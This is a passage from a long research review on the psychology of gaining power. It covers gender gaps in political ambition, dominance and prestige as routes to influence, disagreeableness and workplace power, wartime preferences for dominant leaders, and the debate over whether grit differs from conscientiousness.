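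The figures are higher among people with the usual background for office. Fox and Lawless (2023), in *The Invincible Gender Gap in Political Ambition*, reported three surveys of Americans in law, business, education and politics, the professions most common among state and federal office-holders. In 2001, 59% of the men and 43% of the women had considered running, compared with 62% and 46% in 2011, and 57% and 40% in 2021. Interest in running barely changed over those twenty years, although politics became much nastier and more expensive.

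For the 2021 survey, Fox and Lawless added college graduates with full-time jobs in other fields, which brought the sample to about 5,000. They also asked what steps people had taken toward running for office, counting steps as small as discussing the idea with family or finding out how to get on the ballot.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Had ever considered running | 47% | 32% |
| Had taken at least one concrete step | 30% | 18% |
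| Had run for office | 8% | 4% |

Among those who had considered running, about one man in six and one woman in eight had run. Not all of these candidates sought high office. Lawless and Fox pointed out in *It Takes More than a Candidate* that the United States has more than 500,000 elective posts, and most are local.

The gap between men and women shows how much the decision to run can matter on its own. Women who run for Congress win as often as men and raise as much money. If equal numbers of men and women are qualified, but men run twice as often and voters treat both alike, men will win about two-thirds of the seats. When Fox and Lawless wrote, men held just over 70% of the seats in Congress. The comparison is rough, because the survey counted candidacies for any office and incumbents keep their seats for a long time. Still, candidacy rates alone could produce an imbalance nearly as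 large as the actual one. Personality also affects who considers running. Peterson and Palmer (2021) found in *The Dark is Rising* that people high in narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy were more likely to have considered it.

### An experiment on reasons for standing

Surveys can't easily show which reasons for running for office lead to good politicians, because people with different reasons also differ in wealth, education and much else. Gulzar and Khan (2025), in *Good Politicians*, addressed this with a field experiment in Pakistan that varied the reasons people were given. It presented political office to one group as a chance to help others and to another as a way to gain respect and status. The experiment covered about 9,310 men in 192 villages, according to *Motivating Citizens to Seek Political Office in Pakistan*, a summary by the research network J-PAL.

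Gulzar and Khan found that presenting political office as a way to help others, rather than as a way to gain personally, made people more likely to run and voters more likely to elect them. A year later, it had also brought policy closer to what citizens wanted. These effects appeared under only some of the conditions the researchers tested.

The extra election wins could result from the extra candidacies. The change in policy is more informative, but it has at least two possible explanations. The message may have attracted people who cared more about their neighbours' wishes, or it may have changed how the same sort of people behaved in office by shaping what they thought the job was for. Only the first explanation would mean that people with a certain motive make better politicians. Since the result is a difference between two messages, part of it may also come from the talk of status discouraging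 people.

Good candidates may still want power, since Winter's scoring rules count both unsolicited help and concern for reputation as power imagery. The two messages correspond fairly well to McClelland's distinction between socialised and personalised power, and the experiment came out as he would have expected. The experiment is stronger evidence for that distinction than the word-count studies of managers, although a message about an office differs from a lasting trait of the person who hears it.

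### Leaders who did not seek the job

George Washington, who scored low on the need for power, said he was very reluctant to leave retirement for the presidency. Leaders like him are a problem for the idea that people gain power because they want it. The duty form of Chan and Drasgow's concept can allow for them, since someone who hates leading may still feel bound to accept when others ask.

If duty counts as motivation to lead, it is hard to imagine a leader who lacks that motivation, because nearly everyone who accepts an office could claim some sense of duty. Researchers can test the claim only if they distinguish between the forms of motivation. A sense of duty can also put people in charge who do not much enjoy leading, as it may have done in Hong and colleagues' project teams.

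Leaders' own accounts suggest that many did not simply pursue the role. In *Drivers or Drifters?*, Auvinen, Huhtala and colleagues (2021) asked 1,031 leaders in Finland how they became leaders and sorted the answers into 26 themes. Some leaders described their own efforts, and others described circumstances, such as a reorganisation that left a gap. Those who gave more weight to their own qualities and initiative reported better well-being at work. However, people remember their careers selectively, and some leaders may say they were needed because it sounds more modest than saying they wanted the role.

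In politics, volunteers are hard to separate from draftees, because being asked to run can create the ambition to do so. Fox and Lawless estimated that a typical white woman in their sample had a 23% chance of having considered a run if no political figure had suggested it, and a 56% chance if one had. Elected officials had tried to recruit only 11% of the men and 7% of the women. The officials may have approached people who already seemed interested, in which case the true effect of asking is smaller than estimated.

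Reluctance to lead is usually a disadvantage, though *Hesitant at the Helm* (Tussing, 2018) found that leaders of hospital nursing units who had slight reservations about leading were somewhat more effective than those with none, partly because they gave their staff more say. Stronger reluctance did not help. In a separate experiment, even slight reluctance made people less likely to emerge as leaders, because it didn't fit the common picture of a leader.

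This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that very eager people lose support. But both results could be true if fairly eager people are the most likely to be chosen and only extreme eagerness puts colleagues off. Someone drafted into office, like Washington, would then need something to make up for his reluctance, and Washington had his reputation as the general who had won the war.

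### Is the wish a cause of power or a forecast?

People may say they want to lead because they already expect to be chosen. If so, the wish would predict power without causing it, and strengthening the wish would not help someone's career. Some questionnaires make this problem worse by measuring people's record along with their wishes. For example, one item Cheng and colleagues used was whether a person tends to take charge in most groups.

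Perceived chances play a part in political ambition. In Fox and Lawless's estimates, a typical white man who thought himself "not at all" qualified had a 19% chance of having considered a run, compared with 46% for one who thought himself "very" qualified. In the same models, women's odds of having considered it were about half of men's, rising to about two-thirds of men's after Fox and Lawless allowed for self-rated qualifications and encouragement from others.

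But the forecast is often inaccurate. Among people with nearly identical credentials, 30% of men and 16% of women called themselves very qualified, even though women who run do as well as men. Some of the women may have judged correctly how hard a campaign would be, since most of them expected more scrutiny than a man would get. Even so, if two people have the same chance of winning and only one believes it, only that one will run. The wish then affects who gains power, even though it began as a guess about the odds.

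Feeling qualified is also not enough to make people consider running. Change Research found that 43% of voters felt at least somewhat qualified to hold office, while 28% had ever thought about running. At least 15% of voters therefore felt somewhat qualified or better but had never considered it.

Experiments are the best way to separate the two explanations. In an experiment for a doctoral thesis, Morgan found that developing a picture of oneself as a future leader prompted the wish to lead. The wish can therefore change while a person's abilities stay the same, but Morgan measured the wish, not whether people gained a position. In Gulzar and Khan's experiment, changing the reasons for standing changed both who ran and who won. This is good evidence that motives can cause people to gain office, at least through the decision to stand.

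None of these studies includes a comparable experiment on careers in firms. Cheng and colleagues came closest by controlling for employees' confidence in their own leadership. This should remove part of the forecast, but confidence is not the same as ability. Separating the wish to lead from ability requires measuring both before a career begins, as Finnish researchers could do with military conscripts who later stood for election.

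## Dominant behaviour and influence in groups and firms

People who want power still need others to go along with them, and one way to achieve this is to act as if they were already in charge. Dominance is this tendency to assert oneself and take charge. Other people in the room can observe it directly, whereas researchers have to infer a need for power from stories or speeches.

### Dominance and its neighbours

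A person can want power without behaving dominantly. The treasurer of a housing association might hardly speak in meetings, but quietly arrange for every payment to need her signature and lose sleep when the committee overrules her. She craves control, yet an observer would rate her low on dominance. Someone with little desire for power may still behave dominantly when a situation calls for it. An off-duty paramedic may shout orders at strangers at a road accident, yet turn down the job of team leader for the third time.

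Extraversion is harder to separate from dominance because it includes assertiveness, but it also includes sociability, energy and cheerfulness. Someone who talks to everybody at a party and then happily eats wherever the others choose is extraverted without being dominant. Aggression, which means trying to hurt or frighten people, also differs from dominance. A good judge controls a courtroom without aggression, and a man who screams at other drivers may do whatever his boss tells him.

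Researchers use "dominance" to mean several different things. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, compared definitions across fields. Personality psychologists count both assertive behaviour and the desire for control as dominance. Evolutionary psychologists mean the deference people show to someone they think can coerce them. So "dominant people gain influence" can mean that people gain influence by speaking up or that they gain it by frightening others, and the evidence for these two claims is very different.

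### Speaking first and seeming competent

Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff (2009) studied dominance in the sense of assertiveness. In one study, they put 68 people into groups of four to discuss setting up a non-profit organisation. In another, groups solved maths problems from the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools. Anderson and Kilduff could check whether dominant people were better at the maths task, because every answer was right or wrong and the participants had already reported their maths scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test.

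Group members saw those who spoke up most as leaders. According to Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts*, they also thought these leaders were the smartest, even when the leaders had offered more wrong answers than quieter members. The leaders' SAT scores were no higher than anyone else's. Management Issues' *Survival of the loudest* quotes Anderson as saying that people in the top quarter on dominance gave answers 63% of the time, compared with 36% for those in the bottom quarter, though the two groups were equally competent.

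Anderson's explanation was that dominant people "jumped in first and nobody questioned what they said". Group members can't easily tell who is good at maths, so they treat a confident answer as a sign of ability, though it is not a reliable one. ScienceBlog's *False Confidence* describes University of Kent research in which socially dominant people were more confident in their decisions than others but no more accurate.

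These results don't show that ability is irrelevant to leadership, because students vary less in ability than the general population, which can hide a link between ability and influence. The groups also broke up before members' mistakes could damage their standing. A manager whose confident forecasts keep failing may lose influence, at least in jobs where people can tell that a forecast was wrong.

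### Fear and respect as separate routes

Cheng, Tracy and colleagues tested the kind of dominance that relies on fear. They drew on a 2001 theory by the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, who argued that people can rise in a group through either dominance or prestige. In this theory, dominance means getting one's way by making others afraid, as other primates do. Prestige is influence that others grant freely because they respect a person's skill or knowledge. Humans depend on learning from one another, so people defer to the best hunter in the camp, for example, in exchange for the chance to stay close and learn from him.

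The paper's example of prestige in business is the investor Warren Buffett, whom other business leaders visit for advice. Its example of dominance is Henry Ford II, who humiliated employees and reminded anyone who contradicted him that his name was on the building. But Ford is a poor example of someone gaining power through intimidation, because being the founder's grandson already gave him power in the company.

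The experiment by Cheng, Tracy and colleagues is better evidence. They assigned 191 students to 36 same-sex groups of strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and each member would earn $5 if it was good. Afterwards the students rated one another's dominance on statements such as "I'm afraid of him/her" and prestige on statements such as "I respect and admire him/her".

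Group members also rated one another's influence, and two research assistants rated each member's influence from the videos. For a more objective measure, the researchers compared each student's private ranking with the group's. If a student ranked the signal flares 3rd and the group ranked them 10th, the difference was 7. The researchers added up these differences for all 15 items and counted a smaller total as more influence.

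| Correlation with | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, as rated by group members | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, as rated by outside observers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's ranking to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| How much group members liked the student | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Dominance and prestige were almost uncorrelated (0.01), and each predicted influence after the researchers controlled for the other. This supports the claim that there are two routes to influence, and is hard to reconcile with the view that groups give influence only to people who seem useful to them.

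The size of the effect depends heavily on the measure, though. The correlations between dominance and rated influence are far above 0.4, the level at which Funder and Ozer advised suspicion, and they come from people's general impressions of the same 20 minutes. An observer who saw a student get his way may have rated him as both forceful and influential for that reason. When influence was measured by the rankings themselves, the correlation was only 0.17. A student 2 standard deviations above average on dominance would be expected to end up about 4.5 places closer to the group's ranking than the average student, who was 38 places away.

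It is also doubtful that many of these students were afraid. The average dominance rating was 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and strangers in a laboratory can't do much to hurt each other. The high scorers may simply have been bossy. Intimidation could work better in a firm, where a manager can withhold a promotion, or it could work worse, because colleagues have years to resent it.

In *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, Redhead, Cheng and colleagues followed 263 students in 66 project groups over a 16-week semester. The project counted for 30% of each student's grade. In the second week, both prestige (0.32) and dominance (0.20) were associated with higher rank in the group. After that, students with more prestige tended to gain rank, and gaining rank brought them more prestige. Dominance had no clear effect on later rank.

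This is consistent with the idea that dominance stops raising people's rank as group members get to know each other, but doesn't establish it. The estimated effect on later rank was 0.33 for prestige (95% interval 0.05 to 0.66) and 0.12 for dominance (−0.09 to 0.38). The intervals overlap so much that the two effects could be the same size, and Redhead and colleagues called the result for dominance inconclusive.

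*Dominance benefits men and prestige benefits women in social influence* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which Hemant Kakkar compared how 188 Twitter users described themselves with how often other people retweeted them. Dominance was associated with more retweets for men and fewer for women, and it became less effective over time for both. However, being retweeted is very different from controlling a budget.

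### Personality before a career and power 14 years later

The best evidence on whether disagreeable people rise in organisations comes from two studies in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020). Disagreeable people score low on agreeableness and tend to be quarrelsome, cold and selfish. The participants completed personality questionnaires as students at American universities, and the researchers measured their power at work in 2018, about 14 years later on average. As in the AT&T study, later success couldn't have shaped the earlier scores. The researchers also preregistered both studies, publishing their analysis plan in advance so that they couldn't pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

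In the first study, 457 former students rated their influence over decisions and their ability to reward or punish subordinates, and reported their level in the hierarchy. The second study had 214 new participants, and two to four coworkers also rated each person's power and behaviour. The coworkers largely agreed with the participants about how powerful the participants were.

More extraverted students went on to have more power. After allowing for disagreeableness, the standardised coefficient for extraversion, which can be read much like a correlation, was 0.25 in the first study and 0.24 in the second. Someone 2 standard deviations above average in extraversion would, on average, be about half a standard deviation above average in power. The coefficients for disagreeableness, after allowing for extraversion, were 0.05 and 0.02, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

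Anderson and colleagues also looked for circumstances in which disagreeableness might help people gain power. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very disagreeable or very agreeable ones. Disagreeableness didn't help men more than women, or people in large organisations more than those in small ones. It gave no clear advantage even in workplaces that participants described as harsh and selfish. But agreeable people had no advantage either, so these organisations were not keeping bullies out of powerful jobs.

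The coworkers' ratings suggest why disagreeableness made no difference overall. This table shows how four kinds of behaviour correlated with power and with the personality scores from about 14 years earlier:

| Behaviour at work | Power | Extraversion | Disagreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant and aggressive, such as intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Political, such as building alliances with influential people | 0.49 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
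| Communal, such as caring about others' well-being | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Competent, such as being highly effective at the job | 0.45 | 0.28 | −0.11 |

Extraverts did more of everything that was associated with power. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous, which was associated with having less. When the researchers put both behaviours into one model, the path from disagreeableness to power was 0.11 through aggression and −0.16 through lack of generosity, so the two roughly cancelled out. Christopher Soto, one of the researchers, said in an interview for *Who Gets Ahead in the Workplace?* (Koldas, 2020) that disagreeable people who rely on aggression are "shooting themselves in the foot".

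The path through aggression is more than twice as large as the product of the simple correlations (0.22 × 0.21, or about 0.05), because the model in effect compares people who are equally generous. Intimidating people are usually less generous, so the simple correlations hide part of the advantage that intimidation seems to bring. If the model is right, people do best when they can frighten others and also look after them, which disagreeable people seldom manage.

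But the explanation is less certain than the finding. The coworkers rated behaviour and power at the same time, so some people may have started intimidating others only after they became powerful. *Dominance in humans*, a review, concludes that institutional power and authority tend to bring out dominance. If that accounts for most of the intimidation, aggression may not have helped anyone gain power. The participants also chose which coworkers would rate them, so those who bullied others may have avoided choosing coworkers who would report it.

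The studies provide little evidence about people at the very top of organisations. Participants were about 38 on average, and the first study left out anyone in an organisation with fewer than five employees, which excludes many founders. All the participants had attended elite colleges, which may be why grades didn't predict power among the 317 people in the first study whose grades were available. The confidence intervals for disagreeableness reach 0.14 and 0.15, so a small advantage is still possible. Even a correlation of 0.1 would double the chance that someone in the top 1% on disagreeableness reaches the top 1% in power.

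Anderson and colleagues applied their conclusion to politicians as well as chief executives, but neither study examined elections. Selfishness holds an employee back partly because the colleagues he neglects can affect his career. It may harm a politician less because most voters never meet the candidates, although the party members who help decide nominations may know how selfish he is.

### When people want a dominant leader

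Voters' preference for dominant leaders also depends on whether they have war or peace in mind. Laustsen, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences for dominant leaders*, showed 5,008 people in 25 countries two versions of the same face, one altered to look more dominant and the other less dominant, and asked which they would prefer as leader of their country. People who imagined their country at war chose the dominant face 54% of the time, compared with 42% for those who imagined peace and 46% for those given no scenario. The difference between war and peace was statistically significant in 19 of the countries.

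Most of the samples were students or other volunteers, and a broad jaw isn't the same as dominant behaviour. But when the researchers asked directly about traits, imagining war also made people want a more dominant and less warm leader.

In *What traits do citizens value in leaders during war?*, Laustsen, Mazepus and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,081 Ukrainians about two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began in 2022. They asked some what kind of leader they would want right now, and others what kind they would want once peace returned. On a scale from 0 to 1, people asked about the present rated competence at 0.89, warmth at 0.70 and dominance at 0.53. Those asked about peacetime rated dominance only 0.03 lower, so the war made dominance just slightly more appealing. People who became angrier over the following month also came to want more dominant leaders, while those who became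 more afraid did not.

Conflict inside a group can have a similar effect. *Highly dominant individuals are endorsed as leaders when threat of conflict* (Hedrih, 2023) describes an experiment in which people supported highly dominant leaders, who tend to punish others, when conflict within the group was high but not when it was low.

The review article *Dominance meets competence (2026)* uses this sensitivity to circumstances to challenge the two-route theory. It argues that competence is the only route to leadership, and that people choose a dominant leader when they think dominance will be useful to them, for example in settling quarrels, defending resources or dealing with outside threats. Some of the research that Laustsen, Sheng and colleagues cited is consistent with this view. Dominant people gained only limited status unless they also benefited their group, and Ethiopian hunter-gatherers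 saw many of their male leaders as both dominant and prestigious.

The single-route view explains the results on threat well, and it fits Anderson and Kilduff's finding that assertive people gain influence by seeming competent. It is less convincing for an employee who obeys a bullying manager because she needs the job. She hasn't judged him competent, but she probably didn't choose him either. Fear may therefore bring more influence to people who already control something others need than to people who still have to be chosen. Yet it can also turn followers against leaders already in place. In three studies with 1,246 participants, Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues found that followers responded to dominant leaders by banding together to resist and even topple them.

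## Grit and conscientiousness

Assertive people can gain influence over a group of strangers in twenty minutes, but high office usually takes decades to reach. Many people who get there have lost elections or missed promotions on the way, so persistence looks like an obvious requirement for power. Psychologists study persistence partly as an aspect of conscientiousness, one of the Big Five traits, and partly under the newer name of grit. Angela Duckworth, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues introduced grit in *Grit* (2007) and defined it as "perseverance and passion for long-term goals".

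### What the questionnaires ask

Duckworth's questionnaire divides grit into perseverance of effort, the tendency to keep working hard after setbacks, and consistency of interest, the tendency to keep the same goals for years. Credé, Tynan and Harms (2016), in *Much Ado about Grit*, explained that both might help because mastering a field takes many hours of practice, and people who give up after early failures or keep changing fields never put in those hours. But someone can easily have one without the other. For example, a woman who works hard at the violin for two years, then at chess, and then at local politics has plenty of perseverance but little consistency.

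People rate how well each statement describes them on a scale from 1 to 5. This table sets some of the statements beside similar ones from two widely used Big Five questionnaires:

| Grit | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|
| "I finish whatever I begin" | "Is persistent, works until the task is finished" |
| "I am a hard worker" | "Tends to be lazy" (agreeing lowers the score) |
| "New ideas and projects sometimes distract me from previous ones" (agreeing lowers the score) | "Is easily distracted" (agreeing lowers the score) |
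| "I often set a goal but later choose to pursue a different one" (agreeing lowers the score) | No close match |
| No close match | "Keeps things neat and tidy" |

Someone who agrees with the first statement on the left can hardly disagree with the first on the right. Marcus Credé, the psychologist who led the critique, said in a 2016 Iowa State University press release that many of the grit questions were "almost word-for-word the same" as questions about conscientiousness. Psychologists call this the jangle fallacy, the mistake of believing that two things differ because they have different names.

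The grit and conscientiousness questionnaires differ in places. The grit scale has no items about tidiness, and the conscientiousness scales have few about sticking to one goal for years. These differences matter only if grit predicts something that conscientiousness doesn't.

### Duckworth's early claims

In their 2007 paper, Duckworth and her colleagues tested grit on undergraduates at an Ivy League university, two samples of adults, two classes of West Point cadets, and 175 children in the National Spelling Bee. On average, grit accounted for 4% of the variance in outcomes such as education, grades and staying at West Point, equivalent to a correlation of 0.2, which Funder and Ozer would call medium. Grit still predicted success after Duckworth's team allowed for IQ and conscientiousness.

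Her public claims were often bolder. Nautilus' *The Weak Case for Grit* quotes her telling the New York Times that her measure "beats the pants off" IQ and SAT scores at identifying who will succeed, though she added "in some situations".

The best-known figure comes from a 2009 paper by Duckworth and Patrick Quinn on Beast Barracks, the six weeks of training that new West Point cadets go through before classes start. It reported that cadets who scored one standard deviation above average on grit were 99% more likely to finish. This can't be right, because about 95% of all cadets finish. Credé and his colleagues pointed out that the paper had confused odds with probabilities. A 95% chance of finishing is odds of 19 to 1. Doubling the odds to 38 to 1 raises the chance to about 97.4%, an increase of less than 3 percentage points.

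In NPR's *MacArthur 'Genius' Angela Duckworth Responds To A New Critique Of Grit* (2016), Duckworth accepted the correction but said that the paper's tables were accurate and that she hadn't meant to mislead anyone. The corrected figure can also mislead, by making the effect look too small. The proportion who quit falls from 5% to about 2.6%, so the grittier cadets are roughly half as likely to quit. That difference might matter a lot to an academy that has spent two years selecting them.

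Confusing odds with chance would have mattered much less for a rare outcome. If one cadet in a thousand becomes a general, doubling the odds very nearly doubles the chance. But the study covered six weeks of training, and there is no reason to assume that grit has the same effect on the odds of becoming a general.

### One trait under two names?

Credé, Tynan and Harms combined 584 effect sizes from 88 independent samples totaling 66,807 people. According to NPR, the overall correlation between grit and academic success was 0.18, close to the 0.20 in Duckworth's own paper. Duckworth didn't dispute the size and described her findings as "small-to-medium".

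The correlation between grit and conscientiousness was far higher. NPR reported it as 80 to 98 percent, meaning correlations of 0.80 to 0.98. The top of that range is about as high as a correlation between two measures of the same thing could be. Lechner, Danner and Rammstedt (2019), in *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale*, noted that these correlations include a correction for measurement error.

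With an overlap this large, grit adds very little to what conscientiousness already predicts. Suppose grit correlates with grades at 0.18, conscientiousness correlates with them at 0.22, and the two traits correlate with each other at 0.8. In a model with both traits, the coefficient for grit is (0.18 − 0.8 × 0.22) / (1 − 0.8²), or about 0.01, while the coefficient for conscientiousness is 0.21, almost the same as its correlation with grades. Similarly, Lechner and colleagues report that the coefficient for overall grit in the meta-analysis was −0.02 once conscientiousness was in the model.

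But perseverance did predict academic performance beyond what conscientiousness predicted, with a coefficient of 0.25, compared with −0.05 for consistency. Adding the two halves of the scale together, as most researchers do, had hidden this. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* cites two studies, one of Finnish and one of Chinese schoolchildren, that also found that grit, and perseverance especially, predicted later achievement after allowing for earlier achievement and for conscientiousness or self-control.

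Perseverance, one half of grit, is more than conscientiousness as the usual questionnaires measure it. But the other half, commitment to one goal over many years, was supposed to set grit apart, and it predicted almost nothing.

Duckworth told NPR that she prefers to call grit "a member of the conscientiousness family", with predictive power of its own. On her website, she says that grit predicts who gets through the first summer at West Point more reliably than conscientiousness or self-control does. However, *The keys to success*, a study of special forces selection, calls it controversial whether grit adds anything to standard personality measures.

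Lechner and colleagues make a better argument for keeping the concept. They agree that grit is almost indistinguishable from some parts of conscientiousness, such as industriousness, but they object to testing its predictive value by controlling for the whole trait. If grit is part of conscientiousness, this is like asking whether a student's algebra mark predicts a career in engineering after controlling for her overall maths mark. A weak result wouldn't show that algebra is useless to engineers. It makes more sense to ask which parts of conscientiousness predict success, and persistence, rather than tidiness, could well be the part that predicts power.

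A British twin study supports the idea that perseverance and conscientiousness have a shared basis. People's scores on the two traits correlated at 0.53, but the genetic correlation, which estimates how far the same genes influence both, was 0.86.

### Who stays at West Point and who does well there

Duckworth returned to West Point with a much larger sample. *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success* (Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues, 2019) used data on 11,258 cadets who entered the academy over a decade. The data included three measures taken before training began: the grit questionnaire, college entrance exam scores, and a fitness test that included a one-mile run, pull-ups and sit-ups.

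ScienceBlog's *What factors predict success?* reports that grit was the most important predictor of getting through Beast Barracks, which about 3% of cadets failed to complete. Cognitive ability was the strongest predictor of academic and military grades, but grit and fitness each predicted graduation in four years better than cognitive ability did.

In a later study of 1,140 cadets from one class, *Mindset about Talent Moderates the Effect of Grit on Academic Performance*, Wetzler, Farina and colleagues (2024) found that entrance exams predicted grades much better than grit did. The standardised coefficient for first-semester academic scores was 0.63 for entrance exams and 0.11 for grit. By graduation the coefficients were 0.61 and about 0.10, so grit had not become a stronger predictor of grades over the four years.

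Grit helped cadets stay, and cognitive ability helped those who stayed do well. A career that leads to power requires both. An officer who resigns as a captain will never command a division, but most who stay won't either, because the army has few divisions and chooses among those who are left. The evidence on grit is mostly about staying. It resembles Winter's finding that power-motivated candidates stayed longer in the 1976 presidential race, which kept them in contention but did not make voters prefer them.

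Credé and his colleagues suggested that grit should help most when a task is hard but well defined, as in military training. It may do harm when a task is new and unclear, because people then need to drop a strategy that isn't working. Their example is Albert Einstein, whom Duckworth had used as a model of grit. Einstein persisted with general relativity for years, but he spent some of them on an approach based on a mathematical mistake, and he overcame some obstacles only after consulting better mathematicians. By some accounts, he asked for help so late that David Hilbert nearly finished first.

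Much of politics and business is closer to Einstein's problem than to Beast Barracks. A party leader who keeps fighting for an unpopular policy may lose the job as a result. Duckworth advises people to be stubborn about their highest goal and flexible about the lower ones that serve it. This is sensible, but the questionnaire doesn't specify which kind of goal it means. A politician who has changed parties twice to become prime minister could truthfully report either that he often changes his goals or that he never does.

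### Selected samples and representative ones

Nearly all of the famous results on grit come from studies of highly selected people, and each side of the debate can use this to explain away the other's evidence.

Critics point out that West Point and the Ivy League admit people partly on test scores, so range restriction makes intelligence look less important among their students than it is in the public. Suppose that in the whole population intelligence correlates with success at 0.5, grit correlates with it at 0.2, and the two traits are unrelated. Among people in the top tenth on intelligence, the correlation for intelligence falls to about 0.23, while the correlation for grit rises slightly, to about 0.22, because intelligence accounts for less of the variation in success. A researcher who studied only this group would conclude that grit matters about as much as intelligence.

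*In a Representative Sample Grit Has a Negligible Effect* (Zisman and Ganzach, 2020) tested this on a national survey that has followed Americans born in the early 1980s. According to Nautilus, intelligence contributed 48 to 90 times as much as grit to success in education and 13 times as much to success in the job market. Conscientiousness contributed about twice as much as grit. These ratios compare shares of variance, so they exaggerate the difference, as Funder and Ozer's coins illustrate. A ratio of 13 in variance is a ratio of about 3.6 in correlations, which still makes intelligence a much stronger predictor than grit.

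Duckworth's defenders can reply that selection also narrows the range of grit. West Point's admissions process takes two years, and people who give up easily are unlikely to finish it. The true effect of grit on completing the training could therefore be larger than the studies found. Duckworth also argues that grit matters mainly when people pursue a very difficult goal they care about. A representative sample includes many people who aren't doing this, which may weaken the correlation.

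Selection probably also explains why West Point cadets with higher cognitive ability tended to have slightly less grit. The correlation was −0.09 in Wetzler and colleagues' data, compared with 0.05 in the meta-analysis, which covered all kinds of samples. If the academy accepts people who are either very clever or very determined, cadets who are only moderately clever will have got in partly through determination, so the two traits will be negatively correlated among cadets even if they are unrelated in the general population.

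The representative sample is better evidence about who in the whole population ends up with power. But the final contenders for a top job are more like the cadets. Among ten vice-presidents who are all clever enough to be chief executive, intelligence may not do much to predict which of them gets the job, and persistence could matter relatively more.

What Duckworth calls reference bias also distorts every study that uses the questionnaire, because people judge themselves by the standards of those around them. A cadet may rate himself as only moderately hard-working compared with other cadets when he would rank near the top of any ordinary school. If successful people hold themselves to higher standards, the questionnaire will understate the link between grit and success. High scores are also easy to fake, and Duckworth herself says employers shouldn't use the questionnaire to select employees.

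### Grit and people's careers

The few studies of grit at work have mixed results. Lechner and colleagues analysed a German sample that included 2,246 employed people. Grit, measured with five questions mainly about perseverance, was associated with income, job prestige and job satisfaction after they allowed for cognitive ability and social background. It was more closely associated with what they called engagement, which included working overtime, taking training courses and a positive attitude towards learning. The coefficients ranged from 0.08 to 0.75, but a correlation between self-reported hard work and a self-reported liking for learning isn't very informative about power.

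The reviewed studies did not consistently link grit to higher income. In a large sample of Japanese employees, gritty people reported being more engaged in their work but did not earn more. In a comparison of small samples from 19 countries, grit was related to income in only a minority of the countries after researchers allowed for education and cognitive ability. Grit looked more useful for predicting whether people stayed in difficult jobs. Teachers whose résumés showed more signs of grit were more likely to finish the school year, and gritty sales representatives were more likely to still be in the job six months later.

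Income and job prestige are at best weak proxies for control over other people. None of these studies recorded how many people the participants managed or whether anyone had put them in charge. Evidence on that comes from older research on conscientiousness, a trait that overlaps heavily with grit.

### Do conscientious people become leaders?

Judge, Bono and colleagues (2002), in *Personality and Leadership*, carried out the standard meta-analysis of the Big Five and leadership, using 222 correlations from 73 samples. Unlike Hoffman and colleagues, they included studies of who becomes a leader. The table gives their estimates, corrected for measurement error, for conscientiousness and extraversion:

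| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Leader emergence | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Leader effectiveness | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| All leadership measures, students | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| All leadership measures, government and military | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| All leadership measures, business | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The first row suggests that conscientious people are as likely as extraverts to become leaders. Judge and colleagues thought this might be because conscientious people take notes and keep the work organised, which quickly makes them look like leaders. That fits Hong and colleagues' finding that people with a strong sense of duty came to lead long-running project teams.

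But the figure for business is close to zero. Someone 2 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness would be expected to score only 0.1 standard deviations above average on leadership there, compared with 0.5 for someone 2 standard deviations above average in extraversion. Many studies of leadership emergence used student groups, where the leader is whoever the other members think is leading. They may well choose the student who books the room and writes the agenda. In a company, a boss may come to depend on someone with those habits without wanting to promote them.

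The rows overlap because they divide the same studies in two ways, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the setting and how much from the outcome. Range restriction could also lower the business figure, since firms don't often appoint careless people as managers. But extraversion keeps most of its correlation in business, so range restriction would have to affect conscientiousness much more severely than extraversion to explain the gap. It may do so, because employers can check whether someone finishes their work more easily than they can check how extraverted someone is.

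The kind of work also matters, as it did in the engineering and consulting firms that Magee and Galinsky mentioned. Founders are a separate case because they have no employer to promote them.

### Legislators and the people who elect them

Politicians consistently score higher on conscientiousness than the public in surveys. *The personalities of Danish MPs* compared 81 members of the Danish parliament with 3,612 voters. The MPs scored higher on conscientiousness, extraversion and openness. The more conscientious MPs also had stronger aspirations for power. Overall extraversion was unrelated to these aspirations, because only its assertiveness component was relevant and its enthusiasm component diluted the effect.

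Jarrett (2017), in *US politicians differed from the public*, describes Richard Hanania's survey of 278 American state legislators and 2,586 members of the public of similar age. The legislators were more conscientious, extraverted and agreeable than the public, and less neurotic and less open. The largest differences were in neuroticism and extraversion. The Danish survey also found politicians more conscientious and extraverted than the public, but it found them more open, so whatever draws open people into the Danish parliament doesn't seem to operate in American statehouses.

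One reason to doubt the result for conscientiousness is that people who answer a long questionnaire from a stranger are probably more conscientious than those who delete it. Hanania emailed his questionnaire to thousands of legislators, and fewer than 300 returned it. The Danish response rate was only 46%, though that is very good for politicians. Politicians are also more used to describing themselves as hard-working than most people are.

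Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that conscientiousness helped anyone win. Legislators tend to be well educated and to come from careers such as law, and people who do well in those careers are probably more conscientious than average whether or not they enter politics. Comparing legislators with lawyers who never ran, or with candidates who lost, would be much more informative. A job full of committee hearings and constituents' appointments could also easily make people more organised, or at least make them feel more organised because they have a secretary.

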